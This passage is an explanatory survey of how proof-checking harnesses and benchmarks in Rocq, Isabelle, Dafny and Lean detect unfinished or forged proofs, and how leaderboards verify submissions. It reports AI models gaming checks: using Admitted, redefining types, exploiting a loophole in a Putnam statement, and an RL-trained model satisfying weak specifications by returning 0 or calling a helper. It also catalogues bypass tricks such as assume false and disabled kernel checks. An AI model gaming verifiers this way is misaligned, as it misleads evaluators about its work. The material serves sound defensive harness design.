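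A submission can also switch off parts of the kernel's checking. According to Coq's *Commands*, a chapter of the reference manual, users can disable three checks, either for a whole file or for one declaration:

- The guard check confirms that recursive functions terminate. Without it, Rocq accepts a function that claims to return a proof of False and only calls itself.
- The positivity check rejects inductive types that refer to themselves in a dangerous way.
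- The universe check stops a type from containing itself.

`Print Assumptions` reports declarations that skipped a check, but not as ordinary axioms. For a function defined without the guard check, the manual's example shows the line "ackermann is assumed to be guarded". That function does terminate, and Rocq accepts it if the user writes the recursion differently. A harness that reads the printout has to treat such lines as failures.

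#### Checking the compiled file

*Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) describes a harness with four steps:

1. Search the text for banned commands, including `Admitted`, `Axiom`, `Parameter` and `Declare ML Module`.
2. Compile the file in the theorem's original project and require that no goals remain open.
3. Run `Print Assumptions` on the theorem.
4. Run the separate program `coqchk`, now called `rocqchk`, on the compiled library.

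The last command banned in the first step, `Declare ML Module`, loads a plugin written in OCaml, the language Rocq is written in. A malicious plugin could interfere with Rocq's session, as a metaprogram can with Lean's. The fourth step guards against this because `rocqchk` never runs the submission's tactics or plugins. It reads the compiled .vo files, which correspond to Lean's .olean files, and type-checks their contents and the libraries they depend on. Like lean4checker, it reuses the original kernel, so it repeats any soundness bug in that kernel. Claude Opus 4.6 has found proofs of False in Rocq.

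Rocq Prover's *coq commands*, another chapter of the manual, describes the limits of this check. `rocqchk` ignores notation and short names, so a forged library could make the short name `False` refer to the proposition `True` and then appear to prove `False`. The developers guarantee only that nobody has proved the real proposition, whose full name is `Corelib.Init.Logic.False`.

The same chapter contains several points that matter to a harness:

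- The option `-o` makes `rocqchk` list the assumptions it finds. This list comes from outside the submission's session, but it covers everything loaded, so it can include axioms that the theorem does not use.
- The option `-admit` skips libraries that an earlier run has already checked. This saves time, but an attacker could replace a library between the two runs.
- Compiling with `-vos` skips proofs that end in `Qed` or `Admitted`. The developers intend it for work in progress, and a harness that used it for scoring would accept theorems without checking their proofs.
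- Rocq may run a startup script from the user's home directory before it reads a file. If an earlier submission could write there, it could affect later ones. The option `-q` turns the script off.

#### Virtual machine and native code

Rocq has two fast ways to evaluate a calculation inside a proof. `vm_compute` translates it into bytecode for Rocq's built-in virtual machine, and `native_compute` compiles it to machine code. Neither adds an axiom, so `Print Assumptions` does not show that a proof used either one. A standard axiom audit rejects `native_decide` in Lean but accepts both methods in Rocq.

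A scorer who does not want to trust compiled code can use a Rocq installation configured without native compilation, where `native_compute` falls back to the virtual machine. Floating-point numbers are a partial exception to what the audit omits. According to the Rocq Prover documentation, the rules for their basic operations are axioms, which `Print Assumptions` lists. Fast evaluation uses the processor's own arithmetic and depends on it following the IEEE 754 standard.

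### The Putnam 2025 proofs

Baudart and colleagues first tested Claude on miniF2F-Rocq, a translation of miniF2F with 244 test problems, and gave it only the Rocq compiler. It solved 198 problems correctly. Another 20 files compiled but were invalid, 14 because they used `Admitted` and 6 because they redefined a type in the theorem's statement. A harness that checked only whether files compiled would have counted at least 218 problems as solved, or 89 percent instead of 81.

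They then built a checking tool, `rocq_verify`, which allows only standard axioms and puts the submission inside a module, a named container that keeps its definitions separate. The tool restates the original theorem outside the module and tries to prove it by citing the submitted one. For the odd-number theorem, a submission that redefined `sum_odds` as n² would prove a statement about its own function, so the citation would fail.

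For the Putnam run, the agent worked for about 18 hours of computing time on a machine without internet access. It produced 5,542 lines of accepted proof, and Baudart and colleagues published the axioms behind each solution:

| Axioms | Problems | Subjects | Lines of Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A3, A6, B3, B4, B5 | Combinatorics, number theory | 3,315 |
| Axioms for the real numbers | A2, A4, B1, B2 | Analysis, linear algebra, geometry | 1,922 |
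| Classical logic | A1 | Number theory | 305 |

The agent did not solve A5 or B6.

This list is more informative than a typical Lean printout, because Mathlib uses the three standard axioms almost everywhere. Rocq's basic logic does not assume that every proposition is either true or false, so users who want this principle add it as an axiom. Rocq's standard real numbers also rest on axioms. A scorer who required the message "Closed under the global context" would reject half of the ten solutions, even though they use only widely accepted axioms.

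The module safeguard wrongly rejected two solutions, A3 and B1. Both problems define their own inductive types, and the submission contained a copy of each definition. Rocq treats two separately declared inductive types as different even if their definitions are identical, so the theorem inside the module did not match the one outside. Baudart and colleagues later added a second stage to the tool for such cases. Comparator should avoid this problem in Lean because it matches declarations by name.

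A3 also shows that a clean axiom list doesn't guarantee a correct formal statement. In the problem, two players take turns in a game, and a player with no legal move loses. The first formal version let a strategy return no move at all, so never moving counted as a winning strategy. The agent used this to prove, in 110 lines and without axioms, that the second player wins.

When the researchers asked the agent to close the loophole, it spent about nine hours on a stronger statement before concluding that the formalization was flawed. They then pointed it to a Lean version by Axiom Math, in which the player has to produce a valid move. The agent translated this version into Rocq and proved it in about an hour, again without axioms.

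### Isabelle

Isabelle's placeholder is also called `sorry`:

```isabelle
theorem sum_odds: "(∑k<n. 2 * k + 1) = (n::nat)^2"
  sorry
```

In the interactive editor, Isabelle accepts this and lets later proofs cite `sum_odds`. In an ordinary batch build, `sorry` causes an error unless the option `quick_and_dirty` is on, so a scorer should build with it off. Since a theory file can switch the option on for itself, the scorer should also audit the result.

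In Isabelle, the audit looks for oracles, which are pieces of code that can declare a theorem true without deriving it. `sorry` uses an oracle, and so does the proof method `eval`, which runs generated code much as `native_decide` does. Isabelle marks every theorem that depends on an oracle, and the command `thm_oracles` lists the oracles behind a given theorem, including those used by its lemmas. The command doesn't list axioms that a file adds with `axiomatization`, so the scorer has to check for those separately.

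AI tools also use the `sorry` placeholder to organize their work. *IsabeLLM* (2026), which connects a language model to Isabelle, uses it to find which part of a file still needs a proof. It lists failed proofs, invented lemma names and timeouts as separate types of build error, so a remaining gap does not look like an ordinary failure.

#### A protected type instead of a stored proof

Isabelle's kernel enforces correctness differently from Lean's. Isabelle represents theorems with a protected data type in ML, its implementation language. Ordinary code can create a value of this type only by calling the kernel's functions, each of which applies a rule of logic. For the odd-number theorem, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1 each become a theorem value, and the kernel combines them with the induction rule to produce the final theorem.

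Isabelle's protection of its theorem type blocks the direct route that Limperg used in Lean. But Isabelle normally keeps a theorem without its proof, so if submitted code got around that protection, there would be no stored proof term to replay. The scorer can rerun the whole file in a fresh process, but that also reruns the submitted code. Isabelle can record proof terms for another program to check, although large projects usually leave this off to save time and memory.

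Isabelle theory files can contain ML code, so the build needs a sandbox, as in Lean. They can also change notation. The scorer can deal with this by defining the statement in a separate theory that the submission imports, as Böving suggested for Lean.

HOL Light, another proof assistant with a protected theorem type, has a placeholder called `CHEAT_TAC`. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), a benchmark for proofs about low-level code, marks submissions that use it as CHEATING, a separate verdict from FAIL, TIMEOUT and ERROR. Solvers submit only a proof expression, which the harness pastes into the benchmark's own file. The scorer therefore controls the theorem statement, but the harness still has to run the submitted expression as code.

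### Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes preconditions after `requires` and guaranteed results after `ensures`. *ATLAS* (2025) explains that Dafny translates the code and its specification into a logical condition and passes it to Z3, an automated solver. If Z3 finds the condition valid, Dafny counts the program as verified. The user adds hints when Z3 can't prove the condition, but doesn't write a proof term.

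The odd-number theorem can appear in Dafny without any proof at all:

```dafny
function SumOdds(n: nat): nat {
  if n == 0 then 0 else SumOdds(n - 1) + 2 * n - 1
}

lemma SumOddsEq(n: nat)
  ensures SumOdds(n) == n * n
```

The lemma has no body, so Dafny has nothing to verify, and any program can use it as a fact. Submissions can leave work unproved in other ways. An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, and `assume false` makes everything after it provable. The attribute `{:axiom}` marks an assumption as intentional, and `{:verify false}` turns verification off for a declaration.

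The Dafny verifier's summary does not distinguish an honest solution from a forged one. In an example from *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark in which models restore missing hints, the verifier reports "3 verified, 0 errors" for both an honest program and one containing `assume false`. *DafnyBench* counts the second as a failure. The command `dafny audit` lists a program's assumptions and is the nearest equivalent to an axiom audit.

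Dafny's trusted base is much larger than those of the other systems. It includes Dafny's translation into logic and all of Z3, and a bug in either could make Dafny accept a false claim. A scorer can rerun the verification with another version of the solver, but cannot check a finished proof with a small independent checker.

### Protecting the specification in verified-code benchmarks

A Dafny solver often writes the program as well as the proof, so weakening the specification is an easy way to succeed. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. They protect the specification in three steps:

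1. The harness gives the model a file in which only marked blocks are open. The model returns text for those blocks and cannot edit the specification.
2. A script searches the returned blocks for known tricks, such as `assume(false)` and `sorry`.
3. The harness inserts the blocks into the original file and runs the verifier.

A model could also open a comment in one block and close it in a later one, which would hide the specification between them, but no model tried this. At least one of the tested models solved 82 percent of the Dafny tasks, compared with 44 percent for Verus and 27 percent for Lean.

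*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), a Dafny version of miniF2F, lets the solver return the whole lemma and compares it with the original. Its validator rejects any change to a `requires` clause and any weakened `ensures` clause, but allows additional `ensures` clauses because the original lemma still follows. It also rejects `assume`, `{:axiom}` and any warning that comes from the problem file. Recent versions of Dafny warn about a lemma without a body unless it is marked `{:axiom}`, so these rules should catch the example above too. The validator permits axioms in the benchmark's own library files.

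These checks don't help if the original specification is weak. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source, and judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent badly translated. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on such tasks, with a harness that rejected changed specifications, `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. The model's average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where a verified program earned 1 and one that only compiled earned 0.1.

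*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* traces part of this rise to two kinds of faulty task. In one problem, the specification required only that the answer be non-negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification used a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called that function. Both solutions met their specifications without changing them. The project then used a language model to rate every task, and kept 1,149 of the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks. The best held-out reward on the remaining tasks was 0.247.

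A specification can also omit efficiency requirements. *AxDafny* (2026) translated verified Dafny solutions to programming problems into Python and ran the original tests. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. On medium problems, 6 of 52 passed, and the other 46 exceeded a time or memory limit. None of the failures was a wrong answer, but an ordinary coding benchmark would have rejected most of the programs.

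The table compares the three systems with Lean.

| System | Placeholder or gap | Audit command | Independent re-check | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry` | `#print axioms` | Yes: replay, or a separately written kernel | Kernel, plus the compiler if the scorer allows `native_decide` |
| Rocq | `Admitted` | `Print Assumptions` | Yes: `rocqchk`, which reuses the kernel | Kernel and its virtual machine, plus the native compiler if enabled |
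| Isabelle | `sorry` | `thm_oracles`, with a separate check for added axioms | Only if Isabelle recorded proof terms; otherwise a rerun | Kernel and the ML system that protects the theorem type, plus any oracles |
| Dafny | `assume`, or a lemma without a body | `dafny audit` | No stored proof; only a rerun | Large: Dafny's translation and the Z3 solver |

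## What leaderboards and competitions require

Public scorers of Lean proofs reject unfinished work, but their other rules differ widely. Some run every check themselves on a fixed copy of the submission, while others rely partly on what developers report. Their rules also differ on `native_decide` and on whether others may see accepted proofs.

A proof checker can establish that a file proves the theorem, but a leaderboard also reports facts the checker cannot confirm, such as how many attempts the prover made, what they cost, and whether it found the argument on the web. For those facts, the scorer has to run the prover or trust its developer.

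### Lean Eval

Lean's developers run Lean Eval, whose problems are mostly hard theorems with a known informal proof. According to Lean Eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a solution only has to be correct and pass Comparator, and the benchmark is not meant to measure the code's readability. In November 2026, Axiom Math's prover ranked first, with 264 problems solved.

Under the rules on Lean Eval's submission page, a proof goes through these steps:

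1. The submitter signs in with GitHub, chooses one problem, and gives the exact commit that contains the proof. The repository can be public or private.
2. The service looks up the problem's current statement revision in its own catalogue, so a submitter cannot choose an older and easier version.
3. It stores an encrypted copy of the source before evaluating it.
4. It copies `Submission.lean` and the files in the `Submission` folder into a clean copy of the problem's workspace, and ignores everything else in the repository, including any altered challenge or build file.
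5. It runs Comparator. Both the official kernel and nanoda have to accept the proof.

Each workspace's Comparator configuration file lists the permitted axioms. Solvers may read this file but not change it, so they can find out in advance whether a problem allows `native_decide`.

Lean Eval publishes accepted proofs after two months under an open-source licence. Submitters with a private repository may withhold the proof, in which case the leaderboard shows the result but marks the solution as withheld. Anyone can re-run the check on a published proof with one command. For a withheld proof, outsiders have to trust the organizers, who keep an encrypted copy indefinitely and could recheck it if somebody found another kernel bug.

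The benchmark supports two Lean versions, 4.35.0 and a release candidate of 4.36.0, each with its own version of Mathlib. *Lean Eval* tests that every statement compiles on both versions but does not check that they mean the same thing on both. If a Mathlib definition changed between them, two solvers could prove slightly different theorems under the same revision number. The result records name the Lean version and the exact benchmark commit, so a reader could trace the difference.

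Solvers may import three libraries besides Mathlib. Problem statements may not import these libraries, so a mistake in one of them cannot change what a problem means.

Lean Eval's problem selection puts one entrant at a disadvantage that the checks don't correct. The organizer usually dropped any problem that Harmonic's prover Aristotle could solve with a single query, because such problems seemed too easy. Aristotle therefore scores lower than it would on an unfiltered set, as Lean Eval acknowledges on its leaderboard page.

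### PutnamBench

PutnamBench has 672 problems in Lean, and its maintainers require a paper or preprint describing the method behind each leaderboard entry (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, *PutnamBench*, 2024). In a 2024 copy of the benchmark's instructions, they ask entrants not to post proofs publicly, and they include none in the benchmark. They fear the proofs would end up in later models' training data.

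The maintainers therefore receive the proofs privately, as they did from DeepSeek. For some entries they have used SafeVerify, which rejects `native_decide` by default. But leaderboard readers cannot repeat the check unless the developer also publishes the proofs.

#### Faulty statements

A benchmark without proofs is harder to debug. Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark in July 2024 in a forum thread titled *PutnamBench*. The statements had been cross-checked before release, but users began finding errors within half an hour of the announcement. David Renshaw noticed that a 2008 problem used optional parameters, which have default values. Lean does not require such a parameter to equal its default, so a theorem stated this way may be far stronger than the author intended. Adam Topaz soon found another example.

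Eric Wieser found a problem about triangles in three-dimensional space that defined their area as a volume. A triangle has volume 0, so every area in the problem was 0. Joseph Myers concluded that it is hard to be confident in a formal statement until someone has formalized a solution.

Logical Intelligence's prover Aleph later confirmed his point. The company's *Aleph Prover* reports that the system had solved 637 of the 672 problems by December 2025. Aleph had both the Lean statement and the English original of each problem, and it found 15 problems where the two did not match. It proposed corrections, the company's staff checked each one by hand, and PutnamBench accepted all 15 into the official dataset.

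A prover that is allowed to rewrite a problem can make it easier. To guard against this, the maintainers decide whether to accept each change, and anyone can read the corrected statement. The corrections did not determine the ranking. In its first run, Aleph solved 500 problems without any changed statements, beating the previous best of 462. Without the 15 corrected problems, its final score would have been 622 of 672, or 92.6 percent instead of 94.8.

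A fair comparison with earlier provers would still require rerunning them on the corrected statements, since they had worked on different problems.

#### Runs that developers report themselves

PutnamBench entries also use very different amounts of computing. In March 2025 the top entry had solved 8 of the 657 problems then in the set, using up to 4,096 attempts at each. Two others had each solved 7, with 512 and 596 attempts. Aleph made one attempt per problem by the company's count, but an attempt in its second run could include thousands of calls to Lean, and one successful proof took 27,161.

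The budget can affect a score as much as the prover does. Aleph's second run had a limit of $300 per problem, up from $100, and solved 137 of the 172 remaining problems. The leaderboard lists both runs with their limits. A checker can confirm the 637 proofs, but the costs and the number of attempts are the company's own figures.

Another difference is whether the prover receives the answer. About 60 percent of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench separates the two, so a prover can either be given the correct answer or have to find it. The maintainers supplied the correct answer in their own tests of models. Reports of PutnamBench scores should therefore include whether the prover was given the answer.

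### ProofBench and its change of rule

The testing company Vals AI runs the models on its *ProofBench* (2026) leaderboard itself, using a private set of 100 graduate-level problems. Each model gets 40 turns and then one chance to submit a proof. During those turns it can search Mathlib and run Lean code but cannot use the internet. Vals AI prints the axioms used by every accepted proof and gives no credit if they include `sorryAx` or any other axiom the benchmark disallows.

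Vals AI accepts `native_decide`, although an earlier version of its grader rejected it. Vals AI explains that its instructions to the models forbade new axioms and that `native_decide` does not introduce any, so the old grader was enforcing a rule the models had not been given. Accepting `native_decide` changed the scores of seven models by one problem each.

This reasoning depends on the Lean version. Vals AI checks most proofs on Lean 4.25.2, where `native_decide` relies on general axioms that come with Lean. Since Lean 4.29.0, each use has added a new axiom. If Vals AI upgrades without rewriting its instructions, they will forbid `native_decide`, which they now allow.

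Each problem is worth one percentage point. In late October 2026, four systems had 100 percent and the next four had 99, so one problem separated first place from fifth.

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which describes a very similar private benchmark, requires a proof that the Lean 4 checker accepts. That wording also leaves open whether proofs by `native_decide` count, because Lean accepts them.

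The entrants on ProofBench do not all work under the same conditions:

- Language models submit only the body of the proof, which leaves them no room to add definitions or notation before the theorem. Aristotle and Aleph may return a whole file with helper lemmas.
- Vals AI checks Aristotle's proofs on Lean 4.28, the version that Aristotle uses, with a different version of Mathlib.
- Aristotle runs on Harmonic's own machines, and Vals AI could not switch off its web search. It searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems.

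Vals AI reports that Aristotle solved all 40 problems on which it did not search. It solved 86 in total, so it solved 46 of the 60 on which it did search. These results do not show whether searching helped, since Aristotle may search mainly on hard problems.

A low score on ProofBench can also have little to do with mathematics. DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted but scored only 16 percent, because it usually used up its 40 turns without submitting. Because the test problems are private, outsiders cannot re-run the check and can only read the few sample proofs that Vals AI displays.

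### Competitions and bounties

When prizes depend on the result, organizers need a verdict they can defend without reading every proof. The AIMO competitions on Kaggle use Comparator, which Lean FRO built for them.

The SAIR Foundation wrote its own judge for the second stage of its *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. The problems come from the Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao started. Each problem asks whether one law implies another in every magma. A magma is a set with one binary operation, written ◇.

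For example, the law x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because y can be x. It does not imply x ◇ y = y ◇ x. If a ◇ b always equals a on the set {0, 1}, the first law holds, but 0 ◇ 1 = 0 and 1 ◇ 0 = 1.

The first stage of the challenge asked only for a yes or no. In the second stage, contestants must support each yes with a Lean proof of the implication and each no with a Lean proof that some magma is a counterexample. They submit a Python program rather than the proofs themselves. The program receives the problems and can call a language model that the organizers have chosen.

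The judge generates the theorem's statement as a proposition called `Goal` in a separate file. The submitted code only has to supply a term called `submission` whose type is definitionally equal to `Goal`. Böving had recommended a similar separation to avoid wrongly rejecting proofs. Here it also keeps contestants from writing the statement themselves.

The judge bans nine words, including `sorry` and two commands that could run arbitrary code, `run_tac` and `initialize`. It also rejects proofs that depend on banned axioms. The rules do not mention `native_decide`, but the judge is public, so contestants can run it to see how it treats that tactic. SAIR Foundation promises that the official evaluation will give the same verdict.

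The judge comes with 267 automatic tests. Of these, 79 are either attempts to get around the judge or checks that it accepts valid proofs it once rejected. The attempts include hidden placeholders, added axioms and text that imitates the judge's own output. Four other tests check that a badly formed problem produces an organizer error and never counts against a contestant.

Anyone can use the judge to check a proof, but the final problems are hidden, so outsiders cannot repeat the official run. A public judge also lets contestants privately look for flaws in it. This matters less because in one track the solver can already call the judge repeatedly during its hour on each problem and learn from the rejections.

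#### Proof bounties

TheoremMarketplace pays for proofs through programs on a blockchain. Its checker, SafeVerify, is public, so anyone can run it on a proof before or after submission. But Hanson's forgery showed that SafeVerify's verdict can be wrong.

Bounties are harder to correct than leaderboards, because a benchmark's maintainers can remove a bad entry, but an automatic payment may be impossible to reverse. In a 2024 forum discussion of a proposed bounty system, Carneiro pointed out that Lean wasn't designed for this purpose and that money would encourage people to find exploits. Niels Voss argued that this might not be a bad thing in itself. Users quickly found ways to cheat the system, which disappointed Violeta Hernández, another participant.

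### Benchmarks of open problems

A benchmark of unsolved problems has no answer key, so only the checker and the statement protect it. Austin Hatfield's benchmark, which checks proofs by banning 19 words and printing the axioms each proof uses, shows how the statement can fail. Hatfield (2026) reported in *zero-trust AI benchmark* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had proved one of the 297 problems, number 24 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, in 178 seconds.

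Paul Lezeau explained that the model had proved a trivial upper bound that was already in the literature. The *Formal Conjectures* collection, from which Hatfield took his problems, had wrongly labelled the bound an open problem. Hatfield said he would withdraw the claim and remove the problem.

Hatfield also agreed to switch to Comparator, since his filters could miss changed definitions. The switch would not have prevented this mistake. The proof may have been valid, in which case Comparator would have accepted it, because it compares a proof with the statement but cannot check whether the statement is still an open problem.

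Math Inc.'s *FormalQualBench* has a more convenient format for strict checking. Each problem is a small Lean file with the necessary definitions and one theorem at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator's challenge files have the same format, so anyone with a proof can check it with Comparator.

Some newer benchmarks need to check more than one file. The draft paper *Live Lean Triathlon* describes 110 problems inside a library of interdependent files. Each submission must compile within the whole project, so SafeVerify's single-file replay would not be enough.

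### Proofs that developers check themselves

Developers usually run their own checks when they report a score on miniF2F or a similar benchmark, and these checks vary. The DeepSeek episode showed that a developer can report invalid proofs in good faith.

Outsiders could investigate in that case because DeepSeek had published its miniF2F proofs and two of its PutnamBench proofs. *SafeVerify* has branches for older Lean versions, which make it easier to recheck published proofs. If a paper gives only a percentage, nobody outside the company can check the proofs behind it.

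Companies also announce results without entering a leaderboard. In July 2025, Harmonic announced its solutions to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and some of the proofs used `native_decide`. According to Voss, Kim Morrison reviewed these uses by hand and concluded that they were fine, though "a bit scary" because they caused runtime errors. Manual review was feasible for a handful of problems that many people cared about, but it would not be for every proof on a large benchmark.

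Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* is easier to check. The repository contains Lean proofs of all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, almost 12,000 lines in total, and a single command rechecks them with SafeVerify. Axiom Math specifies which version of SafeVerify it used.

Readers should know some limits of this check:

- The statements come from the same repository as the proofs, so a reader also has to compare them with the competition's problems.
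- The proofs use Lean 4.21.0, so a cautious reader would also run a current kernel on the exported proofs.
- The check cannot confirm Axiom Math's account of the timing, which is that its prover solved 8 problems by the end of the competition and the other 4 in the following days.

GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, is one of the two leads of Axiom Math's prover. This matters little when both the proofs and the tool are public, since anyone can check the proofs with a different tool.

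Publishing these proofs could also weaken PutnamBench as a test, because it now includes the 2025 problems and future models may train on Axiom Math's solutions to them. Its maintainers asked developers to keep proofs private for this reason, but then outsiders cannot check the results. Lean Eval's two-month delay does not resolve this conflict. The proofs still become available for training, so a benchmark that publishes them needs a steady supply of new problems.

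The table compares the main arrangements.

| Scorer or release | What the entrant provides | Who runs the check, and how | `native_decide` | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Eval | Lean files at a fixed commit | Organizers, with Comparator and two kernels | Depends on the axiom list in the problem's configuration file | Yes, once the proof is public |
| PutnamBench | A paper or preprint, with proofs sent privately | Maintainers, with SafeVerify for some entries | Rejected by SafeVerify's default list | Only if the developer publishes the proofs |
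| ProofBench | One proof per problem | Vals AI, by compiling the proof and printing its axioms | Accepted | No, the test problems are private |
| SAIR challenge, stage 2 | A Python program that writes proofs | Organizers, with a public judge | Not named in the rules | Yes for a single proof, but the final problems are hidden |
| Hatfield's open problems | A Lean proof | The organizer, with banned words and an axiom printout | Banned | Yes for published proofs, since the problems are public |
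| Axiom Math's Putnam 2025 proofs | Complete Lean files | Axiom Math, with SafeVerify | Rejected by SafeVerify's default list | Yes, with one command |
| Scores reported on miniF2F | A paper, sometimes with proofs | The developer, with its own checks | Varies | Only if the developer publishes the proofs |

### The debate about unsolved problems

There is no organizer when somebody simply announces a Lean proof of a famous conjecture. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, December 2025) started a discussion about what the Lean community should ask for. Rute saw amateurs using Lean to show their proofs were correct, professional mathematicians using AI to translate their work into Lean, and AI systems starting to prove new theorems. But Lean had no clear standard of correctness for proofs from people or systems that nobody had reason to trust.

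Rute made three requests:

- clear documentation of what the community expects from somebody who claims a proof
- enough testing of Comparator to make it ready when an important claim arrives
- challenge files for well-known open problems, importing nothing except Mathlib.

#### The case for strict rules

A fixed challenge file would quickly settle many disputes. Elliot Glazer wanted a separate file for every open problem, so that anyone could paste a claimed solution into Lean's online editor and see whether it compiled, changed the statement or added axioms. He imagined a website that did nothing except accept proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and report the first error it found. He thought this would also help referees, who may receive a paper that leaves a technical lemma to Lean and not know what they need to check.

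Glazer also had a more ambitious reason. He wanted as much certainty as people can achieve that a famous theorem is true, whether or not anyone was trying to deceive them. He suggested checking the Lean proof in a virtual machine, translating it there into Metamath, a much simpler proof system, and taking only the translation out. This depended on translation tools that Carneiro was still developing. Voss pointed to Metamath Zero, a proof assistant whose designers expected hostile users from the start and so separated trusted statements from untrusted proofs.

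Rute had worried that he was concentrating too much on attacks, since people with implausible claims usually could not get their Lean code to compile. Seven months later, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did compile, which strengthened the case for defending against attacks. Anyone who had applied Rute's proposed standard that week with old software would have accepted the disproof.

#### The case that strict rules burden honest people

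Kevin Buzzard doubted that new documentation would help, because the people who most needed it would not read it and would instead believe a language model that had learned to flatter them. Patrick Stevens suggested adding a button that copies the community's checklist, so that people could paste it into their language model and have it find the gaps. Chris Henson thought no technology would solve the social problem, but that a standard, reasonably convenient tool was still worth having.

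Speaking as an honest contributor, Boris Alexeev said he had posted proofs without knowing they used `native_decide`, and wished he had seen the checklist earlier. He thought the biggest risk when nobody is trying to cheat is a statement that doesn't express the intended problem. A sandbox and a second kernel take time to set up and don't reduce that risk.

Installing Comparator was a burden at the time, and Lean FRO's rule against earlier compilation excludes almost every author's computer. When Alexeev raised that rule, Rute replied that the pursuit of perfect security should not get in the way of reasonable security.

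A strict list of allowed axioms can also exclude worthwhile results. Rute could imagine a good proof that takes one important earlier theorem as an axiom because formalizing it would be too hard. He thought every such axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A reader could accept the result as conditional on that theorem, but a harness that can only pass or fail a proof would reject it.

#### Who should do the work

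Timothy Chow thought the discussion was treating different problems as one. It is much easier to check a claimed proof of a well-known conjecture than a lemma in a preprint, because many people can agree on the conjecture's statement in advance. For the lemma, a referee would have to compare the Lean version with the paper, which is hard even if the author is honest. Chow proposed starting with the famous conjectures.

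He also wanted any standard to specify whom it defends against. A standard needs different defences against a government promoting a flawed encryption system, an AI model that finds subtle bugs without intending harm, and a person who refuses to admit a mistake.

Lean Eval addresses the complaint about burden by having its organizers run the strict checks. Submitters still have to use a supported version of Lean, but they don't have to install a sandbox or rebuild the project on a clean machine. A similar service for famous conjectures could accept a link to a proof and publish the result. The checks would then take authors little time, which would make a strict rule easier to justify.

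Such a service would still need trustworthy statements. Joseph Myers noted that *Formal Conjectures* had more than 4,000 lines of supporting definitions and lemmas not yet in Mathlib. Each definition needs enough proved facts to show that it means what its author intended. Yaël Dillies replied that Google DeepMind was paying him to do more or less this work, and that he was starting with definitions that many Erdős problems use, such as random graphs and planar graphs.
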